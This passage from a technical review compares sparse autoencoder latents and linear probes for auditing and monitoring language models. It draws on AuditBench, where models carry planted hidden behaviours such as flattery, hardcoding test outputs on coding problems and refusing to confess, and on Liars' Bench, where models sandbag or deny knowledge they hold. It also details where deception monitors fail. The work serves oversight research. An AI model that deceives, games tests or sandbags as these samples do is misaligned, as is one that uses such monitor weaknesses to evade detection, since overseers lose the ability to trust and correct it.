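None of these analyses tested whether latents help someone who doesn't know the objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this with an automated investigator. They trained 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of two ways of planting the behaviour and two ways of teaching the model not to confess.

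The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model under test, and in most configurations it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if a classifier judges any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

The SAE tool chooses which latents to show the agent in several steps:

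1. It runs the model on 50 fixed, general questions and records the activations at layer 50.
2. At every token, it keeps the 50 strongest latents.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 discards latents whose labels describe grammar or other low-level patterns.
4. Haiku then scores how well the remaining latents at each token fit a common theme, and the tool drops every token that scores below 0.4.

Ranking at each token avoids the main weakness of the top-20 list. Suppose a broad latent splits cleanly into ten narrower ones, and one of the ten fires at full strength at each token where the broad latent would have fired. That latent still ranks high at that token, so the investigator might see ten different labels but would still see the signal. However, ranking at each token produces a lot of output. If the questions averaged 40 tokens each, the second step would produce 100,000 entries, so the output needs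 heavy filtering before an agent can use it.

Some of the filtering could remove latents that the investigator needs. Goodfire reports about 121 active latents per token, so a limit of 50 discards more than half. Feature splitting could also affect the theme score, although the researchers did not test this. Several related latents that fire together form an obvious theme, but a single latent among 49 unrelated ones may not, whether it is broad or a specific latent that has absorbed the whole signal. The filter would then favour concepts that the SAE spreads over several latents active at once.

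The fixed questions also limit the agent, because it can't choose which text the SAE is run on. One of the planted behaviours appears only when the model believes it is producing synthetic training data, and another only when the user works at Anthropic. General questions may not activate any latent related to these conditions, whatever the SAE's width.

### Why the tool helped so little

The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only chat, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool. That tool was one of a group in which another model writes a large and varied set of prompts, runs the model under test on them, and returns the results, without reading activations. In their March 2026 summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues describe the evidence from SAEs as limited, with an occasional group of directly relevant latents. The activation oracle, a model trained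 to describe activations in words, did better than the SAEs.

The summary gives a slightly higher figure for the agent without tools, about 37 percent. The researchers later found an error in part of their training data that made some of the models write the user's next message as well as their own. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) also uses the benchmark, to test a method that trains models to report their own learned behaviours. It reports a success rate of 59 percent, against 53 percent for the next-best method and 44 percent for the best method that reads the model's internals. These comparison figures differ from the revised AuditBench results, so the 59 percent result does not show that the adapters beat the tool that scored 58.0 percent.

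The SAE was most useful on a model that opposes AI regulation. When the model had learned this from synthetic documents, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with the SAE. The SAE showed latents for AI governance and for criticism of government, and the agent then asked about policy until the bias appeared. Even on this model, the SAE did worse than activation oracles, which led to success in 14 runs, and two of the prompt-writing tools, which did so in 15.

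In other cases, the SAE showed the agent a relevant latent, but the agent still missed the hidden behaviour. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns only the expected test outputs. The SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The latent's label was specific, but it described the subject of the conversation rather than the model's behaviour. A wider dictionary might identify the subject more precisely and still not help the agent find the behaviour.

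Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference between the evidence a tool provides and the agent's success the tool-to-agent gap. They had first tested each tool without the agent, by asking a classifier whether the tool's output pointed to the known behaviour. This is easier than the agent's task, because the classifier is given the answer and only has to recognise evidence for it. The agents also neglected some tools, and never used one for continuing raw text in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools misled them. For example, a model steered towards honesty often reported faults it didn't have, and when the agent was given that model's answers, its success rate on one group of models was 11 points lower than with chat alone.

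This gap affects how to interpret latent 30277. The researchers found it in conditions resembling the test without an agent, since they knew the objective and recognised the evidence. AuditBench suggests that many such discoveries would not lead an uninformed investigator to the right answer. The investigator in AuditBench was a fairly small model, though, and a more capable one might make better use of such clues.

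A monitor does not have to form a hypothesis, so the tool-to-agent gap doesn't apply to it directly. A latent that is useless to an investigator could still be a good detector once the monitor's designers know what to look for. The SAE tool's low success is therefore weak evidence against SAE monitors. AuditBench did not measure how many instances of a behaviour any latent detects.

### Planted objectives as substitutes for natural ones

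How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how easily an investigator finds it. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3 percent of runs with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2 percent with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On that group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone. The model with latent 30277 was also first trained on synthetic documents, so its latents may be unusually easy to find, although it went through further training.

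Minder and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, showed that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. An objective that developed gradually over ordinary training might be more diffuse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones. A single broad latent in a planted model is therefore poor evidence that a monitor would find one for a natural objective.

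Planted behaviours may also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B instead of Llama. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama in the developers' own tests. But if a model rarely exhibits its supposed objective, a latent that does not activate on most of its answers is correct, and those answers should not count against its recall. Researchers therefore need to label individual answers, not just models.

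### Measuring recall for each bias

The replication is well suited to this because its developers published the model and the classifier prompts they used to judge which biases an answer exploits. For each of ten biases, they also generated 100 prompts to which the bias clearly applies. Researchers could do the same for the remaining biases, then measure how often latent 30277 fires on answers that exploit each one. With 100 exploiting answers, a recall of 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Researchers could also estimate the false-positive rate on similar subjects by running the original Llama on the same prompts and keeping only the answers that the classifier confirms exploit no bias.

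They could then train SAEs of several widths on layer 50 of the finished model and repeat the measurement. If a broad latent survives as width grows, its recall should stay similar across biases. If it splits, each of the latents that replace it should have high recall on a few biases and almost none on the others. Averaging over biases would obscure this pattern, so they would have to report the results for each bias separately. The hardest test would be the biases that make the model leave something out.

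Pairs of answers that differ in only one bias would help to identify the successors. *SteerRM* (2026) uses a similar design on reward models. It generates pairs of responses with different formats or styles, finds the latents related to format, and suppresses them during scoring. For the replication, a pair could be the same answer with and without a film recommendation. A latent that changes between the two might just respond to films, so researchers would also need answers to users who had asked for a film recommendation. A latent for exploiting the bias should fire on an unrequested recommendation but not on a requested one.

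## Detectors that combine many latents, compared with linear probes

If a single latent misses too many lies, a designer can monitor a family of latents. They then need a way to find the latents in that family and a rule for combining their activations into one score. They also need to compare the resulting detector with a linear probe, which doesn't require an SAE.

### Finding the members of a family

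Searching the latents' labels is the quickest way to choose latents, but in the game of hidden roles it returned four that stayed off during most of the lies. Labels can also suggest differences between latents that fire on much the same text. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested several latents with labels about coffee and related drinks, using ten words or phrases that each label should cover. Every latent fired on every group of words, and none responded clearly more to its own group. A deception family chosen by label could contain latents labelled as fraud, flattery and broken promises, and still cover far fewer settings than those labels suggest.

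Collecting latents with similar decoder directions should find the latents from a clean split, but it misses absorbing latents such as the one for "short". *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) uses a related measure, each latent's similarity to its nearest neighbour, as a rough indicator of splitting. It compares ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training accounts for how activations affect the model's output. Latents in the second type had closer neighbours, but the researchers could not tell whether this came from splitting or from the SAE placing more latents in influential directions.

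Latents in the same family often fire on different tokens. The parts of a clean split rarely fire at once, and an absorbing latent fires exactly when the broad latent doesn't. Counting which latents fire in the same answer is more promising, because a dishonest report can activate the broad latent in one sentence and a trading latent in the next. But this also picks up latents for any subject that often comes up alongside lies, such as crime.

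The transport method of Suvorikova and colleagues avoids part of this problem by matching a narrow SAE's broad latent to the wide SAE's latents that fire on the same tokens. But they caution that two dictionaries may divide up a signal differently in different contexts. A family of latents found on web pages could therefore differ from one found on an AI agent's trading reports.

With labelled examples, a designer can let the data choose the family. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank latents by the difference in their average activation between two classes,

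$$\Delta_i = \left|\,\overline{f_i}^{\,\text{lies}} - \overline{f_i}^{\,\text{honest}}\right|,$$

written here for lies and honest answers. They then train a classifier on the $k$ latents with the largest differences, an approach known as sparse probing. The ranking favours broad latents. A latent that fires with strength 5 on 2 percent of lies and never on honest answers has a difference of only 0.1, so it ranks below a latent for crime that is on average 0.2 stronger on lies. A classifier with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, like the one in the first-letter experiment, considers the latents jointly and might keep the specialised one.

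Whichever method a designer uses to choose a detector's latents, it is never quite certain which ones belong. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches labelled concepts in images to small groups of latents. For the concept "sports ball", the four images that most strongly activated the matched latent were all about tennis, so the latent did not separate the ball from its usual setting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that changes in the set of active latents do not correspond to changes in a text's meaning. A reworded lie may therefore activate latents outside a detector's fixed list.

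### Three ways to score a family

The simplest rule for combining latents raises a flag when any latent in the family passes its threshold. The second compares a weighted sum of the latents' activations with a single threshold. The third trains a classifier on labelled examples, which usually means learning the weights.

For the weighted sum, one natural choice of weight is the overlap between each latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and the direction for deception, $\mathbf{w}_1$:

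$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i \in F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_1),$$

where $F$ is the family. In the trading example, the broad latent has an overlap of 1 and the combined latent an overlap of $1/\sqrt{2}$. On deception outside trading, only the broad latent fires, and the score is $1 \times 1 = 1$. On deception within trading, only the combined latent fires, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, and the score is $\sqrt{2} \times 1/\sqrt{2} = 1$. The weighting has closed the gap that absorption left.

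An SAE with two latents cannot distinguish an honest trade from a dishonest one, so the combined latent activates on the honest trade and the family gives a false alarm.

| Activation | Broad latent alone | Any latent in the family | Weighted sum | Activation read along $\mathbf{w}_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception outside trading, $\mathbf{w}_1$ | 1 | Flag | 1 | 1 |
| Deception within trading, $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ | 0 | Flag | 1 | 1 |
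| Honest trading, $\mathbf{w}_2$ | 0 | Flag | 1 | 0 |

A wider SAE with a third latent for trading alone would remove the false alarm, because that latent's direction has no overlap with $\mathbf{w}_1$. The linear probe in the last column, $\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{w}_1$, also removes it, without any SAE. In this example, the designer can find $\mathbf{w}_1$ without labelled lies, because the broad latent's decoder direction is still $\mathbf{w}_1$ after absorption.

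The weighted sum and the probe are closely related in general. If the family contains every latent in the dictionary, the sum becomes

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{w}_1 \cdot (\hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}),$$

which is the same linear probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, apart from a constant. It can differ from the ordinary probe only through the reconstruction error. In a set of experiments at Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, found that probes trained on reconstructions generally did slightly worse than probes on the original activations.

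A family can therefore improve on a probe only by leaving latents out or by choosing weights that no single direction would give. Suppose the direction for crime has an overlap of 0.3 with $\mathbf{w}_1$, and an honest article about a robbery contains the crime direction with strength 3. A probe along $\mathbf{w}_1$ scores this article 0.9, almost as high as a lie. If the SAE represents the article with its crime latent alone, a family that excludes that latent scores it zero.

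Trained weights can also be negative, so a classifier can subtract a latent's activation from the deception score. This lets it use latents that stay off during deception, like the one Long and colleagues found.

### False alarms from watching more latents

Each latent in an any-latent rule brings its own false alarms. If $m$ latents each flag a share $p$ of harmless answers, and their errors are independent, the family flags a share

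$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

The table applies this to 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, with $p$ at 0.1 percent.

| Latents in the family | False-positive rate | Honest answers flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 20 | 2.0% | 196 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 1,795 |

Even if the 20 latents together caught every lie, only about one in three flags would be correct. With 200 latents, about one in 19 flags would be correct. If the 200 latents split the lies evenly, each would catch half a lie on average and wrongly flag about ten honest answers.

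Assuming that the latents err independently is convenient but probably wrong, and the family's true false-positive rate could be lower or higher than that assumption implies. If all 200 latents made their mistakes on the same answers, the rate would stay at 0.1 percent, and if no two made a mistake on the same answer, it would reach 20 percent. The rate also depends on where the latents come from. When a broad latent with a false-positive rate of 1 percent splits cleanly into 20 parts, the parts divide its false positives among them, so their combined rate is still 1 percent. The latents that raise the family's rate most are those that respond to something other than deception, such as the combined latent that fires on honest trades.

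A designer could raise the thresholds to compensate. To keep the family's rate at 1 percent, each of 20 independent latents may flag only 0.05 percent of harmless answers, and each of 200 only 0.005 percent. A rate of 0.005 percent is hard to measure, because 200,000 harmless answers would contain only about ten false flags from one latent. A weighted sum needs only one threshold for the whole family, which the designer can set so that 100 of 10,000 harmless answers exceed it.

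### How well linear probes transfer to new lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., Apollo Research, 2025) is the baseline for much of the later work on lie detection. Smith and colleagues report that the Apollo team also tried probes on SAE latents and found that linear probes on activations did better.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) later used the Apollo datasets to test whether a probe trained on one kind of deception detects another. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short role-play scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to lie. After removing ambiguous answers, they had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They then tested the probe on three other situations without retraining it.

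| Test situation | AUROC of the role-play probe |
|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when asked to confirm it did not happen | 0.874 |
| Reporting a trade to a manager | 0.706 |
| Deliberately underperforming on some tasks (sandbagging) | 0.606 |

The information was present in the activations in all three test situations. Yoo and Skapars reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and trained a new probe on each situation. The new probes reached 0.869 for sandbagging and at least 0.936 for the other two. The role-play probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play but only partly for the other situations.

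A more extreme failure occurred on Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In one of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show that it does know. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's own probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies, so it usually gave the honest answers higher scores. A probe trained the same way at the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but still flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which allows false alarms on 1 percent of answers to ordinary instructions.

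A good ranking on this dataset can also be misleading. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, and checking only whether a reply does so gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated the replies that consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, directions derived from having the model play deceptive and honest characters separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions.

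A direction for whether the model knows the answer worked better. It is the difference in average activation between 60 easy questions and 60 that nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial of knowing the answer. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, and narrowly on a third. Someone who searched latent labels for "deception" would have no reason to include a latent for knowing an answer, although detecting these lies may require one.

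Al Zami and colleagues also compared six detectors after setting each one's threshold to flag 1 percent of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. Linear probes are therefore a modest baseline for a monitor that has to handle lies it was not trained on.

### Latents and activations on the same lies

The most direct comparison on lies comes from *Beyond Liars' Bench*. Its researchers trained classifiers on Gemma-2-27B's activations at layer 31 and on the same activations after a Gemma Scope SAE had converted them into 131,072 latents. The training data was 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a separate dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The test lies came from four parts of Liars' Bench:

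- in the convincing game, the model has to convince the user of something false about itself;
- in gender secret, a model trained to hide the user's gender denies knowing it;
- in harm-pressure choice, the model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question;
- in harm-pressure knowledge, it denies knowing the answer to such a question.

The table gives the results for logistic regression, the standard linear probe.

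| Test lies | AUROC, activations | AUROC, latents | Recall, activations | Recall, latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

Latents did not improve the AUROC on any of the four sets and lowered recall on all of them. With either input, detection was clearly above chance only on the convincing game. The researchers also tried four other classifiers and a probe that reads the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. Across the six methods and four sets, latents had a higher AUROC in five comparisons, a lower AUROC in 16, and the same AUROC in three. Three of the five gains came from the simplest method, which uses the difference between the average lie and the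 average honest answer.

The recall of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks. The researchers flagged every answer to which the classifier gave a probability above 0.5, and did not control the false-positive rate. A minimum for that rate follows from the other two figures. Every flagged lie has a higher score than every unflagged honest answer, so

$$\text{AUROC} \ge \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}).$$

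An AUROC of 0.67 and a recall of 0.93 imply a false-positive rate of at least 28 percent. For the latents, the rate must be at least 22 percent. A monitor with either rate would be unusable on ordinary conversations. The latents' lower recall may partly reflect a stricter effective threshold.

Most of the difficulty seems to come from the change in lie type rather than from the SAE. When the researchers trained a separate probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half, again after the follow-up question, the average AUROC was 0.77 for both activations and latents. The latents kept most of the relevant information, but the probe trained on DolusChat did not learn which of them to use for the other lies.

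The study used one SAE width and one layer, and it did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. The SAE also came from the pretrained version of the model, before chat training. The result is therefore evidence against a large advantage for this SAE, but it does not show whether a narrower or wider one would do better.

### Tests on other concepts

Larger comparisons exist for concepts that are easier to label. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and on sets of 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

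In a preliminary comparison of all the available SAEs at the chosen layer, width had little effect on average performance. SAEs with more active latents per token did better, as did classifiers that could use more latents. Splitting therefore does less damage to a monitor that uses labelled examples to select several related latents than to one that depends on a single latent. But the average over 113 tasks could stay about the same even if greater width improved detection of some concepts and worsened it for others. The tasks also test for the content of a prompt, not whether the model is honest about it.

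To test whether SAEs would help in practice, the researchers simulated a user who chose the best of five standard classification methods for each task, based on validation data. When they added SAE classifiers to the options, the user chose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly.

They expected SAEs to do better when training data was poor, and tested them with as few as two examples, with classes that made up only 5 percent of the data, and with up to half the labels wrong. The SAE classifiers did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. Ordinary logistic regression generally did better than the SAE classifier in eight further tasks where the test text differed from the training text, for example by being in another language.

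For a monitor, much of the apparent benefit of latents may come from reading the entire answer, which a probe can also do. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAE classifiers beat the baseline on 2.2 percent of tasks when they read only the last token, and on 19.6 percent when they used each latent's maximum over the passage. The share fell to 8.7 percent once the baseline could also combine information from all tokens.

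Smith and colleagues studied a concept closer to safety monitoring: harmful intent in user requests. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of which included jailbreaks (text designed to make a model comply with harmful requests). They also added instructions that made harmful-looking requests harmless, such as asking for a word count of the text. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets and used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

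A linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations was almost perfect even on new prompts unlike those in its training data. The best single latent did worse, although training the SAE further on chat conversations narrowed the gap. Classifiers with five or more latents generally still did slightly worse than the probe. They were nearly perfect on prompts like those in training but lost more accuracy than the probe on the new ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected a classifier using a few meaningful latents to be less vulnerable to accidental patterns in the training data than a probe using thousands of raw activation values.

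In a reply to Subhash and Josh, a reader questioned what this type of test can establish, arguing that even a perfect SAE might lose to a linear probe. A concept such as "harmful intent" may consist of many simpler features, and a classifier limited to 16 latents would miss some of them, while a probe has no such limit. The researchers also used the same layer for every task, which hurts a sparse classifier more than a probe if the model represents the concept best at another layer.

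Sam Marks, whose team created the original auditing game, raised a related objection to the DeepMind experiments. He thinks they test the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts, and that this hypothesis could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a clear gap on that task still counts against SAEs, whatever its cause.

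The gap matters more than its cause to a designer who has to choose a detector now, but these objections affect what the results imply about deception families. If deception is a combination of many features, a small family of latents will miss some of it at any SAE width, and a larger family comes closer to being a linear probe.

Latents can still make a detector smaller. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) built monitors that label the topic of each token as a Gemma 3 model writes it. They kept 150 latents from SAEs at each of ten layers, 1,500 in total, and compared several ways of choosing them. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over seven topics, for one type of detector on the 4-billion-parameter model.

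| Input to the detector | F1 | Parameters in the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with the largest total activation | 87.4 | 2.1 million |
| Latents that differ most between topics | 96.4 | 2.1 million |
| Activations without an SAE | 96.3 | 20.7 million |

With well-chosen latents, the detector had a tenth as many parameters as one that read the activations, and was about as accurate. However, another of the three detector types did two points better without the SAE. The parameter count also excludes the 3.84 million parameters in the part of the SAE needed to compute the chosen latents.

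The first row concerns a selection rule like the one that led researchers to latent 30277 in the replicated auditing game. Ranking latents by total activation worked nearly as well as the other rules on the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model but failed on the larger one. The failure was worse on text the model wrote itself. There, the detector assigned only 69 percent of tokens to a topic the user had requested, compared with 95 percent when latents were chosen by their differences between topics. Adequate results in one model therefore don't guarantee that a family of latents chosen without labels will work in another.

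Some results favour SAEs more clearly. Mallagundla and Patel cite a study by Gallifant and colleagues in which SAE latents outperformed activations on safety classification, and a system at Rakuten in which SAE classifiers detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes did. But no published comparison on lies shows a consistent advantage for SAE detectors.

### Whether labels make the family unnecessary

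A designer needs labelled examples of lies and honest answers to learn the weights of a latent family, and could use the same examples to train a linear probe. The probe would be simpler, and probes were at least as accurate in most of the comparisons above.

A designer might avoid this objection by choosing the family from the latents' descriptions and weighting each latent by its overlap with a broad latent from a narrower SAE, which requires no labelled answers. But they would still need examples of lies to measure the monitor's recall, and they could use the same examples to train a probe. Having only a few examples does not obviously favour the SAE, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for latents even with very small training sets.

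The objection is weaker where people can't produce the right labels. Marks gives the example of a model that tells people what they already believe instead of what it believes itself. If the two match in every available example, labels can't separate them, and a probe may learn either one. Someone who could read the latents might recognise the unwanted concept and remove it. Marks and his colleagues did something similar with a biography classifier that relied on gender. They removed latents related to gender without using any data labelled for it. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Another commenter doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

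Some evidence suggests that readable components can make a probe transfer better. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each of the 100 principal components of the role-play activations and judge whether it would help detect deception elsewhere. The language model saw no examples from the test situations. Restricting the probe to the 19 highest-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging. These were not SAE latents, and the result comes from one model and one training set, but a designer could select latents in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues pruned SAE classifiers using the latents' descriptions and found smaller gains, of 0.024 and 0.052, on two tasks with shifted data.

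Readable latents can also expose mistakes in the labelled data. In an early version of the DeepMind experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The researchers noticed that only the harmless set contained questions and corrected the data before training the linear probe, so the SAE contributed to the probe's strong performance. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar errors by looking at the text that a linear probe scored highest, although two of them say the search was much easier with latents. In a deception dataset, the lies might all be longer than the honest answers, or all begin with a denial.

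The remaining argument for latents, as in audits, is that they can reveal cases nobody anticipated. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that poor results on known concepts need not count against this use. A linear probe gives one number per answer, while an SAE shows what else the model represented.

This benefit disappears if the detector reduces the latents to fixed categories. Mallagundla and Patel inserted jokes and small talk into business answers. Their detectors had no "none of these" category and mostly labelled the insertions as general news. One version was about as confident on the inserted text as on the real answer, so its output did not show that anything was unusual. A deception classifier trained on three kinds of lie could miss a fourth in the same way, even if a relevant latent fired.

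The readability of latents helps only if someone looks at latents outside the detector's chosen set. A designer could use a linear probe for flagging, then examine which latents are active on lies that the probe missed but users or investigators later found. If many of these lies activate the same latent, the designer could use its other activations to find similar answers, check which ones are lies, and add them to the probe's training data.

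## Nested dictionaries that keep broad latents

The detectors described so far are meant to work around gaps in a finished dictionary. Designers could instead train the SAE so that gaps no longer lower its loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by nesting small dictionaries inside a large one, like Russian dolls. The small dictionaries should learn broad latents, and the large one should add specialised latents without taking cases away from the broad ones.

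### One reconstruction error per prefix

A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in a fixed order and reconstructs each activation several times. The first reconstruction uses only a short prefix of the list, and each later one uses a longer prefix, up to the whole dictionary. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes, the loss is the sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}\Big) \Big\|_2^2 ,$$

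where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ its decoder direction. Training also limits how many latents fire, and a further small term revives latents that have stopped firing.

In the trading example, 6 percent of tokens were deceptive outside trading and 4 percent were deceptive within it. Suppose the first prefix contains only the broad latent and the second contains both.

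| Code | Prefix error on $\mathbf{w}_1$ | Prefix error on $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$ | Average prefix error | Average L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | $0.140\lambda$ |
| Absorbing | 0 | 2 | 0.08 | $0.117\lambda$ |

Under the absorbing code, the first prefix cannot reconstruct lies in trading. Absorption therefore adds 0.04 to the loss and subtracts only $0.023\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the increase is about 17 times the decrease.

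A small amount of absorption still lowers the loss. If the second latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the deception direction, the prefix error rises by $0.04\delta^2$, while the saving is close to $0.04\lambda\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. The loss is lowest at a $\delta$ of about 0.05, where the broad latent fires at 0.95 on lies in trading and at 1 on other lies. A monitor's threshold can easily allow for that difference.

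The protection against absorption requires a prefix boundary between the two latents. If both are in the first prefix, that prefix has zero error under either code, so absorption lowers the loss again.

Bussmann and colleagues found that, on artificial data with a hierarchy of features, general latents kept firing alongside their more specific ones in a Matryoshka SAE but not in an ordinary one. They also examined how SAEs of several widths represented female words in a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but also kept a broad female-words latent that still fired on those names. This is a single chosen example, but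 female words are closer to an abstract concept such as deception than first letters are.

### Feature hedging

A short prefix can also lower its error by mixing concepts. Suppose the broad latent fires with strength 1 on every deceptive token, and its decoder direction is $\mathbf{w}_1 + c\,\mathbf{w}_2$. The average prefix error is then

$$0.06\,c^2 + 0.04\,(1-c)^2 .$$

With $c = 0$, the latent represents deception alone and the error is 0.04. The error is lowest, at 0.024, when $c = 0.4$. The best value of $c$ is the share of deceptive tokens that occur in trading, so the latent's direction depends on where deception appears in the training data. If the latent's strength can vary too, the best single direction is $\mathbf{w}_1 + 0.5\,\mathbf{w}_2$, with an error of 0.02.

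This is feature hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (*Feature Hedging*, 2025) identified as a drawback of nesting. They found that it affects the encoder as well as the decoder, so it changes when a latent fires. If the broad latent's encoder row is also $\mathbf{w}_1 + 0.4\,\mathbf{w}_2$, it gives an honest trade a score of 0.4, a lie outside trading 1, and a lie within trading 1.4. A threshold of 0.7 would still separate the lies from the honest trade. But if the trading component is three times as strong, the honest trade scores 1.2, more than a lie outside trading.

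Chanin and colleagues tested how hedging depends on the relationship between two features by training SAEs with only one latent. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the latent included some of the second, at about a quarter of the first's weight, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove this mixing. When the second feature was more common alongside the first but also occurred without it, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing, because mixing made the latent fire more often. Trading fits the second case better, since most trades are honest.

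They also tested a second feature that was less common when the first was present. The latent then included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. This could make a monitor miss lies in settings where the training text is usually honest. For example, if technical status reports are rarely deceptive in that text, a broad deception latent might contain −0.3 of their direction. A lie in such a report would then score 0.7 instead of 1. AI agents write many status reports, so a designer should test a broad latent on lies in these reports.

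To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had mixed in concepts that the new ones now represent, their decoder directions should move along the new directions. The researchers compared this movement with that of an SAE trained for just as long without new latents, and subtracted what random directions would produce. In Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging occurred at every width they tried but was much greater at 4,096 latents and below. The first prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main SAEs has 2,048 latents, which is within the range where hedging is severe.

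### Rebalancing the prefixes

As a remedy, Chanin and colleagues multiply each prefix's error by its own weight $\beta_m$. A large weight on the short prefixes prevents absorption but encourages hedging, while a small weight discourages hedging but allows absorption. With zero weight on the short prefixes, the result is an ordinary SAE.

The trade-off is gradual in the trading example. In the table, the first prefix has weight $\beta$, the full dictionary has weight 1, and $\lambda$ stays at 0.1. Each fault is calculated as if the other were absent. At equal weights, the amount of hedging is 0.25 instead of 0.4, because mixing in the trading direction also worsens the full dictionary's reconstruction of lies outside trading.

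| Weight on the first prefix | Trading direction in the broad latent's decoder | Strength of the broad latent on lies in trading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hedging adds some of the trading direction to the encoder, and absorption subtracts some, so a suitable weight can make the two effects roughly cancel. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated this with one general feature and three specific ones, each present in 15 percent of the samples with the general one. With a weight of 0.25, the SAE recovered all four features almost perfectly.

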